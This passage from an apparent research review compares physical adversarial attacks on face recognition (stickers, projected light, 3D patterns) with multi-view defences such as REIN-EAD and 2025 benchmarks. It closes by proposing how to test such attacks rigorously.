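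Researchers set the match threshold in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues set the false accept rate at 0.01%, and Zhou and colleagues at 0.1%. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* used the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy on a standard test, which doesn't fix the false accept rate in advance. The impersonation rates in these papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

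The choice of victim matters too, but a low starting similarity between attacker and victim doesn't always lead to a poor result. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the pair that started with the lowest similarity, −0.08, reached only 0.21 with the sticker, but another pair went from 0.03 to 0.41, the second-highest result. The two people who tried to pass for person 3 reached 0.35 and 0.41, and the two who tried to pass for person 4 reached 0.21 and 0.24. Some victims may be easier to imitate, though two attempts on each are too few to tell.

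Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the victim for their projected-light attack. The table shows successful attempts, where an attempt succeeded if at least one image was above the threshold.

| Victim | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|
| The same celebrity for everyone | 23 of 25 (92%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| One of three celebrities, chosen at random | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
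| The attacker's five closest matches in a database | 44 of 50 (88%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

Picking similar victims brought no visible benefit. But each test used different volunteers, and the one-image rule pushed every rate so high that a modest advantage would be hard to see.

An attacker who will accept any of several victims is more likely to succeed than one who must match a specific person. If the chance of matching each victim is 29%, as with FaceAdv on CosFace, and the attempts are independent, the chance of matching at least one of three is about 64%. Sharif and colleagues had a similar advantage when they replaced victims after failed attempts.

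In systems that return the closest person, the number of people enrolled affects both evasion and impersonation. The near-infrared study also tested Cohen and Sharif's method on image files, with full knowledge of each model. On a database of 725 people, evasion averaged 89% and impersonation 23%. On databases of 150 and 80 people, the gap was only 1 and 3 percentage points, respectively. When more people are enrolled, more of them could outrank the wearer, which helps evasion, but more could also outrank the victim, which hinders impersonation. The databases also differ in pose, expression and lighting, so size may not fully explain the results.

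Extra photographs of the wearer should, by contrast, make evasion harder, because the pattern has to beat the best match among them. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a test with ten reference photographs of each of ten participants, added to two public databases. The participants walked towards the camera and moved their heads within a 15-degree range. In several frames, the model still scored a stranger from one of the databases above the participant's own reference photograph. This counts as evasion in a system that returns the closest person, but it doesn't help an impersonator who needs to be matched to a particular person.

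## Whether laboratory results carry over to deployed systems

In most of the physical tests described so far, researchers chose the camera, its position and the lighting, and many used the same model to design the pattern that they then tried to fool with it. An attacker targeting a deployed system may control none of this. Wang and colleagues surveyed 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 and list 26 that tested attacks under controlled conditions and only four that tested them under uncontrolled conditions. The other ten appear in neither list.

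The four uncontrolled studies used phones that unlock by face and ordinary apps with a built-in camera. These are real products in changeable light, but the person holding the phone still controls the camera's position. In some laboratory studies, researchers photographed wearers in a controlled room and sent the pictures to a commercial recognition service, so they knew the viewpoint but not the model. Wang and colleagues say that physical attacks have mostly targeted classic models because security research lags behind the development of new models.

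### What the attacker no longer controls

If the camera's position is unknown, an attack may have to work at angles that were not tested in the laboratory. Suppose a camera hangs one metre above face height and a person walks towards it, looking straight ahead. The camera looks down on the face at about 6 degrees from 10 metres away, 11 degrees from 5 metres and 27 degrees from 2 metres. FaceAdv's volunteers raised and lowered their heads by only 20 degrees, at a fixed distance. A camera across the hall would add a large yaw, and a system that combines many frames makes evasion harder still.

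Some systems also check for a living person, for example by looking for blinking or asking the person to turn their head, and some use a depth sensor to measure the shape of the face. These checks are mainly meant to stop people from holding up a photograph or a screen, and they may not stop someone wearing a sticker, who has a living, three-dimensional head. But a request to turn gives the system a view that the attacker did not choose, and a flat sticker has less influence on a system that also compares face shapes. AT3D's solid pieces change the shape as well, and other researchers have used projected light against systems that measure depth.

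Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* that NIST's large evaluations of face recognition cover props such as photographs but do not explicitly address adversarial patterns. The sticker trials can't fill this gap either. Zheng and colleagues, for example, compared only embeddings, so their results don't show whether the wearers would have passed a liveness check.

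Staff are another obstacle. The PadvFace sticker measures 13 by 5.8 centimetres and sits in the middle of the forehead, where any guard would notice it. Zheng and colleagues left hiding it to later work because they considered the attack "far from satisfactory" even without that requirement. Staff who only review the software's matches can catch an impersonator by comparing the two photographs, but they are much less likely to catch an evader, because a missed match gives them nothing to review.

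### A new model and a new view at once

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well their impersonation stickers transferred. They made the stickers using ArcFace and measured the average similarity between ten wearers and their victims on three other models. The table adds the ArcFace results for comparison.

| Model | No sticker | Komkov and Petiushko's method | PadvFace | Rise with PadvFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
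| ArcFace | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| CosFace | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| MobileFace | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| CurriculumFace | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

PadvFace's highest score, 0.38 on CosFace, overstates the sticker's effect because that model already gave the bare faces 0.30. The sticker added only 0.08, the smallest rise in the table. A CosFace system would also need a threshold well above 0.30 to avoid accepting strangers, whereas 0.38 on ArcFace could count as a match. On the three new models, the rise was about 40% to 60% of that on ArcFace, but this comparison is rough because models can spread their scores differently. Zheng and colleagues give no thresholds or success rates for these models, and they did not design the stickers to transfer between models.

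The camera in these trials moved by no more than 5 degrees, so they barely tested the attack against a new model and from a new view at the same time. The Face3DAdv simulations tested both together. When conditions changed from yaw alone to mixed, the pattern's success rate fell by about a sixth on the model used to make it and by more than half on a different model.

Larger adversarial patterns transfer better from one face recognition model to another. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on 100 pairs of faces in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, using patterns made by the Face3DAdv method. When they made the patterns on a CosFace model and tested them on an ArcFace model, impersonation succeeded for 28% of pairs with a pattern that covered 8% of the image and for 55% with one that covered 12%. The success rate for evasion rose from 44% to 68%.

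Transfer also matters less if the attacker can submit trial images to the target and learn from its scores. Two such attacks impersonated the victim for every pair without knowing the model's internals. An attacker can't make the many attempts these attacks need at a door that locks after a few failures, but might be able to with access to the same software elsewhere.

### Viewpoint as a resource for the defender

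In 2017, sceptics of adversarial attacks on road signs argued that an attacker can't control how a car approaches a sign. A defender of a face recognition system can apply the same idea by deliberately collecting several views, using extra cameras, a moving camera, or an instruction to turn the head. The attacker then has to prepare for every view the system might use, because the system needs only a few in which the adversarial pattern is weak.

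An attacker can respond by computing a pattern that stays consistent on a three-dimensional head. If the pattern works across all the views, extra pictures only produce more wrong answers. Yang and colleagues are well placed to test this, since some of them had also worked on Face3DAdv, which prepares a pattern for turns of up to 15 degrees.

The REIN-EAD defence starts with one picture of a face. An ArcFace network turns the picture into an embedding, and a second network combines it with the embeddings from earlier pictures. A small third network sets how far the camera rotates around the head, and the cycle repeats up to 16 times. The system finally compares the combined embedding with the enrolled photograph.

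The camera learns where to move by trial and error. After each move it receives a reward

rₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − γLₜ

where Lₜ is the recognition error after move t and γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count slightly less. Ignoring γ, suppose the error starts at 0.8, rises to 0.9 after one move and falls to 0.2 after the next. The rewards are −0.1 and 0.7, and their total of 0.6 is simply the first error minus the last. A move that briefly makes recognition worse therefore costs nothing overall if it leads to a better view. An earlier version, EAD, considered only the next step and tended to return to views it had already seen.

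Yang and colleagues built the system up in stages, so the effect of having more views can be separated from the effect of using them well. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded. Ordinary EOT produced the flat pattern, and Face3DAdv produced the three-dimensional one.

| System | Flat pattern | Three-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 100% | 98% |
| Several random views, combined without training | 5% | 77% |
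| Several random views, combined by a trained network | 19% | 31% |
| Trained network that also chooses the views (EAD) | 4% | 11% |
| Full REIN-EAD | 1% | 7% |

The results in the second row support both sides. With extra views alone, the flat pattern almost never succeeded, as the defenders would predict, but the pattern prepared for a turning head still succeeded for about three quarters of the pairs. Only the trained systems reduced that rate much further. In evasion attacks against the full system, the three-dimensional pattern succeeded for 14% of pairs. One of the paper's tables lists the success rates without a defence as 98% for evasion and 89% for impersonation, but others swap the two figures.

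The defence succeeded even though Yang and colleagues limited the camera's rotation to prevent views in which the pattern was out of sight. The limits appear to be in radians, in which case the camera could move 20 degrees to each side and 14 degrees up or down. The pattern had been made with Face3DAdv to work across most of that range. A deployed system would not need these limits, and the test does not show how much a view from 40 degrees would help.

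The experiment was easier than real use in other ways. The heads were computer models built from single photographs, and they held still while the camera moved. Rendered views scored 0.58 on average against the original photograph of the same person. Even with no pattern, the full system judged only 89% of 2,000 pairs correctly, about the same as the undefended model. A shop or a border gate is more likely to have a few fixed cameras than one that circles the head. A system that simply pooled their pictures would resemble the second row of the table more than the last.

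### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows how the system works can prepare for it. Yang and colleagues applied EOT to the defender's moves by computing patterns over many random camera movements. In separate attacks, they tried to corrupt the system's memory of earlier views and to keep the camera still. For EAD, which takes four steps, they also optimised a pattern through the whole chain of pictures and movements. This last attack needed too much computer memory to extend to the 16 steps of REIN-EAD.

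| Attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, evasion | REIN-EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camera movements | 8.3% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| Corrupting the memory | 1.0% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Keeping the camera still | 9.4% | 16.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Whole chain | 7.3% | 15.8% | Not run | Not run |

The attack success rates for REIN-EAD are suspiciously low. The ordinary Face3DAdv pattern, computed without knowledge of the defence, achieved 7.4% for impersonation and 13.5% for evasion, more than any of the adapted attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary pattern, so the adapted attacks must have missed better patterns. The whole-chain attack on EAD must have missed better patterns too, because it did worse than the one based on random movements. Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal used to improve the pattern may have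 faded or grown out of control over such a long calculation.

REIN-EAD was also weaker against larger patterns. Its training patterns covered 10% of the image. When the Face3DAdv pattern grew from 8% to 12% of the image, the success rate rose from 14% to 34% for evasion and from 7% to 16% for impersonation. The experiment is good evidence that a system can use several views to resist a pattern made for those views, but it does not establish how well the system would resist a determined attacker.

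### What the 2025 benchmarks measured

A shared benchmark could make such comparisons easier, but the main recent ones concentrate on altered image files. Tremoço and colleagues organised a competition at a 2025 biometrics conference in which teams submitted systems to detect adversarial images or to recognise faces despite them. The organisers made the images without access to the teams' models, using ArcFace as a stand-in where an attack needed a model, so the competition tested whether attacks transfer from one model to another.

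The final test used good-quality portraits like those on visa applications. The table gives attack success rates against the winning recognition system.

| Change to the image file | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of black lines | 71% | Not tested |
| Corrupted pixel values | 82% | Not tested |
| Computed noise in small patches | 41% | 20% |
| Computed noise that allows for changes of scale | 14% | 6% |

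Neither of the two most damaging changes involved optimising a pattern. A grid of black lines hides parts of the face from any model, much as an ordinary mask does, so its 71% result is little evidence about adversarial design. The winning team blurred each image before computing the embedding, which removes fine noise but would probably work less well against the coarse patterns that survive printing and distance.

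With the same computed noise, evasion succeeded about twice as often as impersonation against three of the four entries. The organisers describe impersonation as harder across all the teams, but it succeeded more often than evasion against the fourth entry. That system had an error rate of 39% on unaltered images, so its results are weak evidence for or against the organisers' claim.

In the detection contest, the best system missed 0.2% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. Its designers built it to find fine traces of computed noise. A camera photographing a printed sticker may not record such traces, so the result may not hold for worn patterns. Neither contest varied head pose or distance as a test condition.

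Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, prepared a fixed set of adversarial images that tend to transfer from one system to another, so testers don't have to compute a new attack for each system. A tester runs the system on the set once and counts the errors. Zhang and Sun chose the images so that the scores would agree with those from slower methods, and they report that testing is more than 200 times faster. Because developers could train a system to pass a fixed test, the set can be reshuffled with a secret random number.

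The images cover pixel noise, accessories such as glasses, and natural changes. Zhang and Sun mention camera angle as a possible cause of errors, but their worked example of a natural change is radial distortion, which bends the picture like a wide-angle lens. Unlike a change in camera angle, bending a frontal picture does not reveal the side of a nose or hide part of a sticker. A fixed set of images could still work well for testing the effect of viewpoint if it showed the same patterned heads at many yaws, pitches and distances, because every new model would then be tested on identical views.

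### What a sound test would include

Suppose researchers make an evasion pattern for head yaws of −20, 0 and 20 degrees. They could test it at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, at two distances and under two kinds of light, which gives 20 configurations. The views at 10, 30 and 40 degrees would be held out. As a control, they would also record each wearer in every configuration with an ordinary design on the same object. At five seconds per recording, this comes to less than four minutes of video per person.

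The researchers would run the recordings through at least one model they had not used to make the pattern, at a threshold with a stated false accept rate. They would report each configuration separately, along with the average and the lowest success rate. Clothing, masks and make-up sold as protection against face recognition need the same test. For example, a garment that stops software from detecting a person from across a street may leave the embedding unchanged once the camera has a clear view of the face.

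The number of people tested limits what these results can prove. Even if a pattern works for every wearer in a test, its true success rate could be lower than 100%. The table gives the lowest true rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time.

| Wearers, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

Extra video frames don't make up for a small group of wearers, because frames of one person resemble each other. Small groups also make an attack's success rate in its weakest configuration look lower than it is. If a pattern truly works for 80% of people in each of 20 configurations and researchers test ten wearers, there is about a 92% chance that at least one configuration will show a success rate of 60% or less by luck, assuming independent results. Researchers can correct for this by finding the weakest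 configuration with one group of wearers and remeasuring it with another.
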